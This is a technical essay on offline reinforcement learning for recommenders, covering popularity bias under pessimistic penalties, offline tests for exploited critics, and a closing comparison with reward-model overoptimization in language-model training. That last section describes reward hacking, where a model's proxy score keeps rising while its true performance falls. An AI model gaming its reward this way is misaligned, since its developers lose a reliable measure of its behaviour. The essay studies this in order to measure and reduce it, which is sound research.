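Gao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind VPQ) argue in a 2023 paper that cautious methods for limiting overestimation make recommenders repetitive. They link this to the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer. Logs contain the most data on popular items, so estimates for other items are less certain, and a penalty on uncertainty pushes the policy toward popular items and categories. Users tire of the repetition and leave. If this is right, a strong penalty on a retention critic could reduce retention.

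### Repetition and next-day return

Gao and colleagues looked for signs that repetition drives people away in the logs of two services. KuaiRand-27K records about 322 million interactions between 27,285 Kuaishou users and 32 million videos over one month in 2022. LFM-1b records about 1.1 billion listening events by 120,322 users of the music service Last.fm. For each user and day, the researchers calculated a repeat rate:

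number of viewing events / number of unique videos (or unique categories).

Someone who views videos 20 times in a day, but only five different videos from three categories, has a repeat rate of 4 for videos and 6.67 for categories. For music, the repeat rates are for tracks and artists instead.

Active users tend to return whatever they see, so Gao and colleagues grouped users by their number of daily viewing events. In nearly every group, the chance of returning the next day fell as the repeat rate rose. Activity probably still varied within each group, but that should have made the decline look smaller, since heavier users tend to have higher repeat rates and also to return more.

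This is still only a correlation. Users partly choose what they repeat, especially in music, where someone can play one album all day. A user who is losing interest in an app may stop exploring it before they stop opening it. Other observational evidence has the same weakness. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues found that deep engagement with diverse content was among the best predictors of long-term retention. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Kuaishou users with more active interests over a week also had higher seven-day retention.

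An experiment at Twitter shows how such a correlation can mislead. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019) found that users with more structurally diverse networks of contacts were more likely to stay. The researchers then randomly varied which accounts Twitter recommended to newcomers. This changed the diversity of the newcomers' networks as intended, but retention was about the same at low, medium and high diversity.

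Experiments that varied content don't settle the question either. In a Spotify experiment from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), more personalised recommendations increased engagement but made each user's listening less diverse. The paper warns that lower diversity can make customers more likely to leave eventually. In a small study reported in *WatchLens* (2026), people left the platform at similar rates whether their lists of videos came from a single category or mixed five.

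### How DORL rewards variety

Gao and colleagues' remedy is DORL, short for Debiased model-based Offline RL. Like MOPO, it trains a policy on simulated experience and penalises uncertain predictions. A learned user model predicts how each user would react to each item. The error in simulating one recommendation is the mismatch

G(s, a) = [ r̂ + γV(ŝ′) ] − [ r + γV(s′) ], on average,

where r̂ and ŝ′ are the predicted reaction and next state, r and s′ are the real ones, and V is the true value of a state under the policy. Averaged over the situations the policy reaches in simulation, the mismatch equals the gap between its predicted and true performance. MOPO's guarantee holds if the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch everywhere.

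The mismatch combines an error about the immediate reaction with an error about how much the user's next state is worth. Gao and colleagues argue that MOPO's penalty makes the second error worse by narrowing what users see. DORL therefore trains on the reward

r̂ − λ₁ × uncertainty + λ₂ × variety of the logs in that state.

The uncertainty is the largest variance that any of several user models predicts for the user's reaction. The variety is the entropy of the behaviour policy, which is high if the old recommender showed many different items in that situation. To estimate this entropy, the program searches all users' logs for the current user's last few items, in any order, and counts which items came next.

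The variety term is the same for every item the policy could recommend now, so it can't favour one directly. Instead, it raises the long-term total for items that lead to situations where the logs are varied.

Gao and colleagues present the entropy term as a way to relax pessimism, but it is also partly a cautious measure, because logs with more varied actions are safer to learn from. If a sequence of items appears only once in the logs, it has only one recorded next item, so its estimated entropy is as low as possible, however varied the old policy was. The term can therefore discourage rare situations as well as repetitive ones.

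### What the penalty did in simulation

Gao and colleagues tested DORL on simulated users built from two Kuaishou datasets, KuaiRec and KuaiRand. A session ended after 30 recommendations, or earlier if a category repeated within a window of four. The table gives averages over training. "Dominance" is the share of recommendations from the most popular categories, which together cover 80% of the items in the training data.

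| Method | KuaiRec: total reward | Session length | Dominance | KuaiRand: total reward | Session length | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User model, no penalty | 12.0 | 15.6 | 0.36 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 0.31 |
| MOPO | 11.4 | 12.8 | 0.48 | 10.9 | 25.0 | 0.34 |
| CQL | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.39 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 0.78 |
| BCQ | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| DORL | 20.5 | 26.7 | 0.38 | 11.9 | 27.6 | 0.30 |

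The fairest test of whether caution favours what is already popular compares MOPO with the same kind of user model without a penalty. On KuaiRec, the penalty raised the reward per recommendation by 16% but shortened sessions by 18%, and dominance rose from 0.36 to 0.48. A stronger penalty increased dominance further. On KuaiRand, the penalty barely changed reward or session length. Most of DORL's advantage on KuaiRec must come from the variety term, because removing MOPO's penalty gained only 0.6 points.

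MOPO's penalty made its recommendations less diverse than they would otherwise have been, but even these were less concentrated in the dominant categories than the logs were. About 80% of the training items belong to those categories by definition, so a policy that picked training items at random would have a dominance of roughly 0.8.

CQL and BCQ did far worse. Gao and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, from which these methods could hardly learn when users quit. Popularity may not be the reason, since CQL's dominance on KuaiRec was almost the same as DORL's, but its sessions were about an eighth as long.

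With their rule for ending sessions, Gao and colleagues also assume part of what they set out to show. The person in their example, who watched 20 videos from three categories, would have left by the fourth video under this rule. When they made simulated users more tolerant of repetition, other methods that train on a user model could beat DORL. DORL's long sessions are therefore evidence that it avoids repetition, but not that real users would stay longer as a result.

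### Better estimates or a reversed penalty

Later work kept this test and changed how the policy treats poorly known items. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *ROLeR*, argue that neither caution nor exploration helps much if the predicted rewards are wrong. ROLeR replaces each prediction with the average reaction of the most similar users. It then multiplies the result by one minus the average distance to those users, so rewards shrink for a user with no close match. In the printed formula, a given user's factor is the same for every item, so it doesn't penalise rare items more than popular ones. ROLeR keeps DORL's variety term.

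*DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) updates the rewards throughout training. A second agent picks reference users who are similar to the current user but different from one another, and the system averages their predicted reactions to estimate the reward. The penalty is the size of the latest change in the estimate, divided by a measure of how representative the reference users are. It therefore penalises estimates that are still changing, whether or not the item is popular. With ROLeR's fixed rewards, DARLR's total reward on KuaiRec dropped from 35.2 to 32.5, and with ROLeR's fixed penalty it dropped to 32.9.

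*Aggressive Exploration in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Better Recommendations* (Shi, Wang and Jing, 2025) introduced BRAVE, which adds λ times the predicted variance to the reward instead of subtracting it as a penalty. BRAVE also drops the variety term. The last row of this table shows a policy trained on the simulated users' true reactions.

| Method | KuaiRec: total reward | Dominance | KuaiRand: total reward | Dominance |
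|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORL | 20.5 | 0.38 | 11.9 | 0.30 |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 0.44 | 13.5 | 0.40 |
| DARLR | 35.2 | 0.49 | 13.8 | 0.42 |
| BRAVE | 28.3 | not given | 13.3 | not given |
| True rewards | 36.7 | 0.56 | 14.4 | 0.41 |

ROLeR's lead over DORL on KuaiRec is not entirely due to better rewards. In the ROLeR paper's experiments, DORL scored 24.4 when it used ROLeR's improved network for tracking the user's state and its starting representation of items.

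In the last row, a policy that knew every simulated user's reaction recommended popular categories more often than MOPO did on both datasets, which complicates the popularity objection. On KuaiRec, its sessions were shorter than DORL's, but its reward per recommendation was about twice as high. Popular categories are popular partly because people like them. The *ROLeR* and *DARLR* papers both treat dominance as something to keep within a range rather than minimise.

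Adding diversity terms can still help when a system also has an uncertainty penalty. The system in *Reward Balancing Revisited* (Shu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used the penalty with two diversity terms and scored 14.1 on KuaiRand, compared with 11.3 without the diversity terms.

BRAVE seems to provide the best evidence against caution. With the same type of user model, penalising variance scored 11.4 on KuaiRec, ignoring it scored 12.0, and rewarding it scored 28.3. Shi and colleagues tried rewarding variance because the model predicted higher variance for items that users turned out to like than for items they didn't.

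But this variance is the model's estimate of how much reactions vary, which may not reflect a lack of data. For clicks, it depends on the click rate *p*: the variance is p(1 − p), or about 0.05 at a click rate of 5% and 0.21 at 30%. When most items get few clicks, high variance is therefore partly a sign that users like an item. BRAVE's bonus may work as a second estimate of what users like, and MOPO's penalty, if it used the same variance, would have penalised items for being liked. That would be a good reason to replace this penalty, but not to abandon caution.

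Shi and colleagues attribute their smaller gain on KuaiRand to its training data, which they say came from random recommendations. According to the *ROLeR* paper, the training data came from the ordinary feed, and only the test data came from random recommendations. Shi and colleagues also left ROLeR out of their comparison, although it had scored higher than BRAVE on both Kuaishou datasets.

### When a rare item can win

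Defenders of pessimism reply that an unpopular item is not necessarily an uncertain one. Suppose 30% of a million viewers liked a popular video and 40% of 1,000 viewers liked a rare one. A pessimistic rule that scores each video at two standard errors below its observed rate gives them 29.9% and 36.9%, so it picks the rare video. If only 32% had liked the rare video, its score would be about 29% and the rule would pick the popular one. At that rate, the rare video would need about 2,000 viewers to be picked. Pessimism therefore holds back a rare item only when its advantage is small compared with the error in its estimate.

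Ignoring uncertainty can also lead to the wrong choice. In an example from *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the worse of two options has only one record. Choosing the option with the higher average then means choosing the worse one about 16% of the time, even with plenty of data on the better one.

A rare item may not need many records of its own if the model can generalise. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) gives the example of a user with only three interactions, all with Avengers films. A recommender can suggest the next Avengers film to this user with very high confidence. The same reasoning applies to a new film whose cast and genre resemble those of well-known ones.

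An experiment with 8.6 million Netflix subscribers supports this reply. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared a frozen recommender with one that received 60 days of routine improvements. The improved system recommended the top 5% of titles less often and moderately popular titles more often, but the least popular half of the catalogue hardly benefited. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and days with at least one play rose by 0.21%. Aridor and colleagues attribute the shift away from the most popular titles to better inference, arguing that a recommender favours popular titles when it has weak evidence about a user's other tastes. The improvements also changed how the system weighted different user actions, so better inference may not account for the whole effect.

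The reply works only if the penalty measures the error in an item's estimated value. Policy constraints and CQL's penalty respond to rarity instead, so they can penalise a rare item whose value is well known. A learned measure of uncertainty can also track popularity. *Rethinking Missing Data* (2022) explains that recommenders tend to underestimate users' interest in rare items they like, and that an uncertainty estimator trained on those errors learns to link low popularity with high uncertainty.

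Calibration cannot help an item that has neither records nor informative features. A pessimistic policy won't show the item, so the system never collects the evidence that would lower the item's penalty. *ConAlign* describes how Kuaishou gets around this. With a small fixed probability, its system inserts a random video from the full candidate pool at a random position in the feed, and trains a separate predictor on users' reactions. In live tests, the whole system improved long-term engagement and the diversity of users' interests. However, *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each user has a limit beyond which unfamiliar content stops helping and may do harm.

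### Unfamiliar weights are not unpopular videos

The objection is weaker for systems like RLUR, where the action is a set of fusion weights that affects the ranking of popular and rare videos alike. Penalising an unfamiliar set of weights keeps the mix of videos close to what the old weights produced, whether or not those weights favoured popular videos.

In the content example, caution stops the policy at a share of 0.3 when the best share is 0.4. The cautious policy therefore shows too little of the content, whether that content is mainstream pop or local folk music. Popularity bias can still enter earlier in the pipeline, through the choice of candidates or predictions that underrate rare videos, but a penalty on the weights doesn't cause that.

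Caution about weights may instead work against unusual users. The logs contain few states like theirs, so the critic's estimates of how they would respond to unusual weights are less certain. A pessimistic policy would then give them weights that suit the majority, even when different weights would bring them back sooner. Tencent and Kuaishou judge their fusion-weight policies mainly by viewing, interactions and retention, which don't show whether this happens. A platform could check by comparing how much the weights vary between users under cautious and less cautious policies, and whether users with rare habits return less often under the cautious ones.

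## Whether offline tests can detect an exploited critic

If a platform could tell from its logs which policies exploit their critics, it could reject those policies before deploying them. It can't use the critic's own score to detect exploitation, because the policy was trained to raise that score. In the content example, the score keeps rising as the actor moves the share to 1, although true retention ends up well below where it started. Checking the critic against held-out logs doesn't help either, because they contain only the shares at which the critic is accurate.

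An offline test can detect an exploited critic only if it uses evidence about the policy's own actions that doesn't come from the critic. Many of the usual tests have little or no such evidence.

### Predicting the next logged item

The most common test hides the next item in each logged session and checks whether the recommender ranks it near the top. In *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023) found that 22 of the 24 papers at major conferences between 2017 and 2022 that tested reinforcement learning recommenders on logs used this method. They argue that it rewards imitation, since a policy scores lower when it replaces a mediocre logged item with a better one. It also scores each recommendation separately, although the purpose of using reinforcement learning is to improve later outcomes.

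The test can also miss severe overestimation. Suppose a critic greatly overrates one video that never appears in the logs and ranks it first for everyone, just above the video each user watched next. The top-20 hit rate would still be 100%, but a platform that shows one video at a time would show every user the overrated video. A good critic can also fail this test, which may explain the poor result for ranking by VPQ's Q-values alone.

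Some datasets leave little for planning to improve. In *RL4RS*, a dataset and test suite from the games company NetEase, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2021) trained a model to generate sequences of five items. They compared the sequence built by picking the best item at each step with the five best sequences from a wider search. On Yoochoose, one of the datasets used to test VPQ, the step-by-step sequence scored 1.26 times the average of those five. On NetEase's own data it scored 0.62 times the average, so planning had more to offer there.

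*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation with Explicit User-Item Interactions Modeling* (2018) uses an offline test in which the policy can choose only from the items in the logged session. Every choice therefore has a recorded user reaction, but the policy can't choose the unlogged items that an exploited critic would rate too highly.

### Reweighting the logs

Importance sampling estimates a new policy's return from old sessions. It weights each reward by the same policy ratios that REINFORCE uses in training, multiplied together for all the choices up to that point:

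estimate = average over sessions of Σ γᵗ × (product of the ratios up to step t) × rₜ.

Importance sampling doesn't use a critic, so a critic's errors can't affect its estimate of a new policy's value. The estimate is right on average if the platform knows the old policy's probabilities and the logs cover everything the new policy might do. A policy that always sets the content share to 1 fails the second condition. Every logged session gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero however good or bad the policy is.

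Partial overlap between the logging policy and a new policy may not be enough to evaluate the new policy offline. RLUR draws its eight fusion weights from normal distributions. If a new policy shifted the mean of each distribution by one standard deviation, the importance ratios would vary so much that about 3,000 logged requests would carry as much information as one request under the new policy. For sequences of two requests, it would take about 9 million logged sequences to match one sequence under the new policy.

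Researchers therefore cap the ratios or their products. *Session-Level Optimization*, published in July 2026, capped them at 10 and compared the resulting estimate with one from a learned model of user feedback and with a doubly robust estimate, which combined this model with importance sampling. The logged sessions had an average return of 0.5855.

| Training method | Importance sampling | Feedback model | Doubly robust |
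|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next item | 1.3065 | 0.5279 | 0.6046 |
| Predict the next item liked or played in full | 1.3317 | 0.5384 | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE, up to 10 ratios | 1.4677 | 0.5395 | 0.6306 |

The first method only imitates the logs, so its true return should be close to 0.5855, but the importance sampling estimate is more than twice that. The paper attributes the gap to the cap on the weights and to errors in its estimate of the old policy. The cap can't explain an estimate that is too high, because no reward is negative and capping a weight can only lower the total. Errors in the old policy's estimated probabilities are a more likely cause. A platform can check for them by averaging the uncapped weights, which should come to about 1.

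The methods rank in the same order under all three estimates, but the estimates differ for another policy. In the paper, raising REINFORCE's training cap from 0.5 to 10 lowered the importance sampling estimate by 21%, to below that of the imitation baseline, but left the doubly robust estimate at 0.6306.

A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses reweighted logs to correct the model's errors. It is roughly unbiased if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are accurate. But the corrections come only from logged actions, so when the policy being tested takes an action that isn't in the logs, the estimate is just the model's prediction.

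In the NetEase tests, importance sampling rated a CQL policy 130.61 times as good as the logged one. When Wang and colleagues limited each step's ratio to between 0.1 and 10, almost every sample hit a limit and four of the five policies scored exactly 1.00. The doubly robust estimate was 2.20 for CQL and 1.24 for PPO, which had trained by interacting with a simulator. But in the simulator, PPO earned a reward of 160 and CQL earned 104. NetEase didn't try CQL on users, so it is unclear which result for CQL was accurate.

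Deffayet and colleagues also point out that if a team trains and evaluates a policy with the same ratios, the policy looks optimal whatever its true performance.

*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) describes another way to limit the variance, which is to evaluate only small changes to the current policy. In the content example, such a test would correctly show that raising the share helps at 0.2 and no longer helps at 0.4, but it couldn't measure the effect of a jump from 0.2 to 1.

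### Training a second critic

Fitted Q evaluation keeps the policy fixed and trains a new critic for it, preferably on logs the original critic never used. The policy's score is the new critic's average prediction at the start of a session. Since the policy wasn't optimised against this critic, the critic's random errors are as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' fresh critics, for example, lacked the original critic's bias toward overestimation.

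The new critic still has to rate actions that the logs don't contain, and it repeats any error that comes from a shared assumption. In the content example, a second straight line fitted to different users would be almost identical to the first, so it would also predict a total of about 14.2 for a policy that keeps the share at 1, when the true total is 11. Deffayet and colleagues warn that errors in offline training and offline evaluation are probably correlated, which can make a test favour the wrong method.

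Another suggested test is to estimate what the policy would earn if it could use only actions that the logs cover. The platform could probably reject a policy that does badly even under this restriction, while one that does well and stays within the covered actions is a fairly reliable improvement. It is hard to decide how close an action must be to a logged one to count as covered.

### Tencent's conservative estimator

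Zhang and colleagues built a cautious form of fitted Q evaluation to screen policies before launch. The score is

V(π) = average of Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the first states of logged sessions.

To get Q, they train a new critic with CQL's loss, in which α again sets the strength of the penalty. The printed formula maximises this loss, which must be a misprint because that would make the errors as large as possible. The new critic learns from the last 10% of sessions, which the policies did not train on. They set α to 0.0005 and γ to 0.95, train for 5,000 rounds and average the critic's predictions over 5,000 starting states.

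| Policy | Offline score |
|---|---|
| TD3 | −648.162 |
| UWAC+TD3 | −297.053 |
| BatchRL-MTF, random exploration only | 3.023 |
| BatchRL-MTF | 4.126 |
| CQL+SAC | 5.194 |

CQL+SAC is the CQL policy from the live test. The last four policies went live, and they rank in the same order here as they did on time spent in the app. The order doesn't match on positive interactions, where UWAC+TD3 came first, although Zhang and colleagues call the two sets of results completely consistent. The lowest score has no live result to check it against.

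The penalty is small for policies that stay close to the logged behavior and much larger for those far from it. In the simplest case, CQL's formula lowers an action's value by only 0.0045 per step when the new policy chooses it ten times as often as the logs do. The ranking of the three policies with positive scores therefore probably comes mostly from ordinary fitted Q evaluation rather than from the penalty.

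For actions far from those in the logs, no recorded outcomes counteract the penalty, so it can lower the critic's predictions for as long as training continues. The lower predictions then enter the targets for other actions. TD3's score of −648 probably reflects how far its actions were from the logs and how long the new critic trained. It is not a believable forecast of satisfaction, since the reward adds up viewing and interactions. The estimator is useful as a warning, but the size of a negative score is a poor guide to how much harm a policy would do. UWAC+TD3, for example, scored −297 and cut time in the app by about half a percent.

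The test is only partly independent of the methods it ranks. Its data are separate, but it uses the same penalty as CQL's training, so the CQL policy learned to score well under almost the same rule. That policy scored 26% higher than BatchRL-MTF offline, but in the live test it led on the time metric by only about 0.1 percentage points. Since CQL also did better live, the shared penalty may not be why it ranked higher offline.

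BatchRL-MTF had its own advantage because the team chose its limit on shifts and its critic's learning rate by comparing offline results, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Scoring the same policies with α set to zero, or with a penalty based on disagreement between critics, would show how much their ranking depends on the test.

The estimator also can't distinguish a harmful departure from a useful one. If the best fusion weights were far from any in the logs, a policy that found them could get a large negative score too.

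### Scoring logged items one at a time

Liu and colleagues test UnifiedRL offline without a critic, using weighted GAUC (group area under the curve). The test data are items that the previous policy showed. An item counts as positive if the user watched it for more than 10 seconds, and its weight is its reward plus 1. The new policy sets the fusion weights, which give each item a score. Weighted GAUC is roughly the weighted chance that a positive item outscores a negative one for the same user.

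An exploited critic can't inflate this measure directly, and the measure ranked six methods in the same order as the live test did, for both watching time and valid consumption. Six methods can be ranked in 720 different orders, so the match is unlikely to be luck. However, the five reinforcement-learning policies all learned from small changes to a working policy, and their live gains suggest that none had drifted to very bad weights. The match therefore doesn't show that the measure would detect a policy that had drifted that far.

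The data include only items the old policy chose to show, so new weights could order those items well and still fill the feed with other candidates that users dislike. The measure also scores each item separately. In the content example, if people watch almost every item of the type for more than 10 seconds, the measure would favour showing nothing else, even though too much of it drives them away. Chen and colleagues note that evaluations of recommenders often treat each recommendation as a separate problem, which can be inaccurate when actions are linked over time.

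### Simulators and fully observed data

A simulator can supply a reaction to any recommendation, including ones the platform never made. *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (2022) describes simulators as a compromise between estimates from logs and experiments on users.

A simulator can expose an exploited critic if the policy did not train in it. A policy that trains in the simulator can correct its critic's overestimates, which removes the problem the test should detect. In NetEase's simulator, TD3 earned a reward of 178.1 on the single-page task, the highest of 12 interactively trained methods, although Tencent and Kuaishou both considered TD3 unsafe to launch. The best method that learned only from logs scored 127.4. To test offline learning, researchers have to train the policy on a fixed log and use the simulator only for the final evaluation, as Jeunen and Goethals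 did.

Training and testing in the same simulator also lets a policy exploit the simulator's errors. On the single-page task, NetEase's simulator had an average error of only 0.5, but its predictions of individual rewards were off by about 36, when the average reward was about 92. The errors mostly cancel out over logged pages, but a policy can learn to choose pages whose rewards the simulator overestimates. On the multi-page task, PPO earned 43% more in the simulator than a policy that imitated the logs. In a month-long live test, PPO raised sales value by 24% over the old system. These comparisons aren't identical, but they suggest that the simulator exaggerated the gain. It still ranked the four systems that went live correctly.

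Choosing the simulator that fits the logs best can worsen overestimation. In *EasyRL4Rec*, a code library for this kind of research, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained policies on several models of film viewers. The models used different numbers of negative samples, which are extra examples of items that training treats as disliked. Models with fewer negative samples predicted ratings more accurately, but policies trained on the most accurate model had high predicted rewards and low true ones. The "true" rewards were themselves partly predictions, because the library fills in missing ratings with another model.

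Fully observed data make most of this guessing unnecessary. *KuaiRec* (2022) introduced the Kuaishou dataset on which Gao and colleagues tested DORL. One part records how 1,411 users reacted to 3,327 videos and covers 99.6% of the possible user-video pairs. The larger part is closer to an ordinary log and covers 16.3% of pairs.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used the two parts to check how well offline tests rank models. They trained 123 configurations of conventional recommenders on the sparse part, then ranked them on held-out sparse data and again on the dense part. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. τ was negative under every evaluation design they tried, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. The best model on the dense data never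 ranked above 27th on the sparse data. On MovieLens, a film-rating dataset, τ was mostly positive but never above 0.43.

None of these models used reinforcement learning. Parajuli and colleagues also suggest that KuaiRec's lack of time order and their own use of watch ratios as ratings may have contributed to the reversal. Still, a team that used the sparse KuaiRec data to choose its recommender would have done worse than if it had chosen at random.

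Dense data are also a limited test of a retention critic. They contain only one reaction for each user and video, so they can't show how a user would react after ten similar videos or when the user would open the app again. Researchers have to add a rule for when users leave, and the results then depend on that rule, as DORL's did.

### Cheap checks

Some failures can be detected without estimating the policy's value. With rewards capped at 3 and a discount of 0.95, RLUR's true total must lie between 0 and 60, so any prediction outside that range is wrong. Because shorter return times are better, an exploited retention critic's predictions are more likely to fall below 0 than to rise above 60. Such a range check would have caught the exponential growth of TD3's values at Tencent.

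Many bad predictions stay within the range. In the content example, total daily retention can be anywhere from 0 to 20, so a prediction of 14.2 passes. The platform can narrow the range by calculating the totals for users with long histories. If hardly any of RLUR's users had a total below 10, an average prediction of 5 would be a warning.

The platform should also look for actions at the limits of their range. This check catches the policy in the content example, which ends at a share of 1, and would have caught TD3's extreme weights. But some weights may belong at a limit. For instance, RLUR predicts short views, and zero may be the right weight for them. The platform should therefore compare how often the new and old policies choose the same extremes.

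Disagreement among critics is another warning sign if it is much larger for the policy's actions than for logged ones. This test should use critics that the actor didn't train against. UnifiedRL penalizes its actor when its 24 critics disagree, so their agreement about the actor's final choices is weak evidence that it hasn't exploited them. A large gap between the original critic's score and the scores of new critics would be more direct evidence of exploitation, although critics that share an assumption can all make the same error.

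The strongest check is a small live test that compares predicted with realised returns. In the content example, the critic predicts that 70.9% of users will return the next day when the share is 1, but only 55% do. With 1,000 users, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so a single day would be enough to detect the gap of about 16 points. Measuring a typical retention gain can take tens of millions of observations, but an exploited critic's error may be far larger than any real gain and so take far fewer to detect.

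RLUR's full prediction covers months, but a platform can test it one session at a time. After each return, it calculates

observed reward + 0.95 × prediction for the next session − prediction at the last request.

This should average zero. If the critic's predictions for the new policy are all too low by 10, most of the error cancels and the average is only 0.5. That is still easy to detect, because 400 sessions give a standard error of 0.05 if the result has a standard deviation of about 1.

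A holiday or a news event could produce a similar gap. To rule this out, the platform can make the same calculation for users who are still on the old policy. The Bellman equation holds for whatever action the user received, so an accurate critic should show no gap in either group. A gap that appears only under the new policy means the critic is wrong about the actions that policy prefers.

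## Whether critic exploitation is a case of proxy overoptimization

Chatbot developers have a problem much like the one in the content example. They can't ask people to judge every answer a language model gives, so they train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The answers improve at first, but with more training they get worse even as the score keeps rising. This is called proxy overoptimization, which means optimizing a stand-in measure so hard that it keeps rising while performance on the true goal stalls or falls. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

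If critic exploitation is a case of proxy overoptimization, recommender teams can use measurements and remedies from language-model research. They would also face its hardest problem, which is that the target itself may be wrong.

### How the true score rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurement of proxy overoptimization. (This Gao is at OpenAI and is not on the VPQ or DORL team.) Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. They then optimised language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

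They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

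best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much of the optimisation goes into real improvement, and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower the result. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to *d* throughout. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted later results with *n* up to 60,000.

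Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting point, worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

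### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for the overoptimization curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Removing the reward model did not eliminate overoptimization, just as reward hacking occurred in *GRADE* without a critic.

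Proxy overoptimization also doesn't require a reward model trained on preferences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes language models trained on rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical test outside the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from *M* comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain is at most

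σ × √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) ),

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term comes from the same mathematics as maximisation bias. *M* comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The practical advice is to let *K* grow with the logarithm of the data. If it grows more slowly, the policy misses improvements, and if it grows faster, the policy risks overoptimization.

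They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy about as well. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

This would be discouraging for a platform that hopes to fix its critic with a bigger log, but the theory probably doesn't carry over in full. It assumes that comparing answers provides no information about any others. But nearby fusion weights have similar effects, so a critic can learn more from each record than the formula allows. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, rather than training policies.

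### Matching the parts

Most parts of an offline recommender have a counterpart in language-model training.

| Offline recommender | Language model |
|---|---|
| Critic, trained on logged outcomes | Reward model, trained on comparisons |
| Behaviour policy | Reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning |
| Policy constraint | KL penalty |
| Pessimism based on disagreement between critics | Ensembles of reward models |
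| Exploration with each new policy | New comparisons of the latest model's answers |

TD3+BC's objective also has the same form as the standard RLHF objective for language models, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives as the reward model's average score minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. TD3+BC uses a critic in place of the reward model and squared distance in place of the KL divergence.

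Remedies have also moved from one field to the other. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) lowers the estimated value of responses that the behaviour policy doesn't support, which is the idea behind CQL. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that ensembles of reward models can substantially reduce overoptimization. Retraining the reward model on new feedback also slows it, but each round helps less than the last.

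The content example even produces one of the OpenAI formulas. Let *x* be the distance that the policy has moved from a share of 0.2. The critic predicts a gain in retention of 0.1x, and the true gain is

x × (0.1 − 0.25x).

This is the best-of-n curve with α = 0.1 and β = 0.25. If the policy draws its shares from a normal distribution of fixed width, *x* is also proportional to *d*. True retention peaks after a move of 0.2, at a share of 0.4, and returns to its starting level at a share of 0.6. The example shows that fitting a straight line to a narrow log is enough to produce the curve. It isn't evidence about real platforms, since the formulas agree because the example uses a quadratic.

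### Where the match is imperfect

A recommender's critic predicts something that the platform can later observe. If RLUR's critic predicts that a user will be back sooner than usual, the platform can check that prediction against the actual return time. Language models usually have no such outcome. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem whose reward is missing, so developers have to construct one from data. They can ask people to judge new answers, but those judgments can be wrong, whereas return times are measured directly. Critic exploitation is therefore easier to detect than overoptimization of a language model's constructed reward, provided the platform runs the policy on some users.

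Unlike a typical reward model, a critic also trains on its own outputs. The OpenAI proxies stayed fixed while the policy moved away from its starting point, but RLUR's critic changes along with the actor because the actor's choices enter its targets. Most reward models score a whole answer at once and treat each prompt as a separate problem, so there are no later steps whose errors could carry back into earlier estimates.

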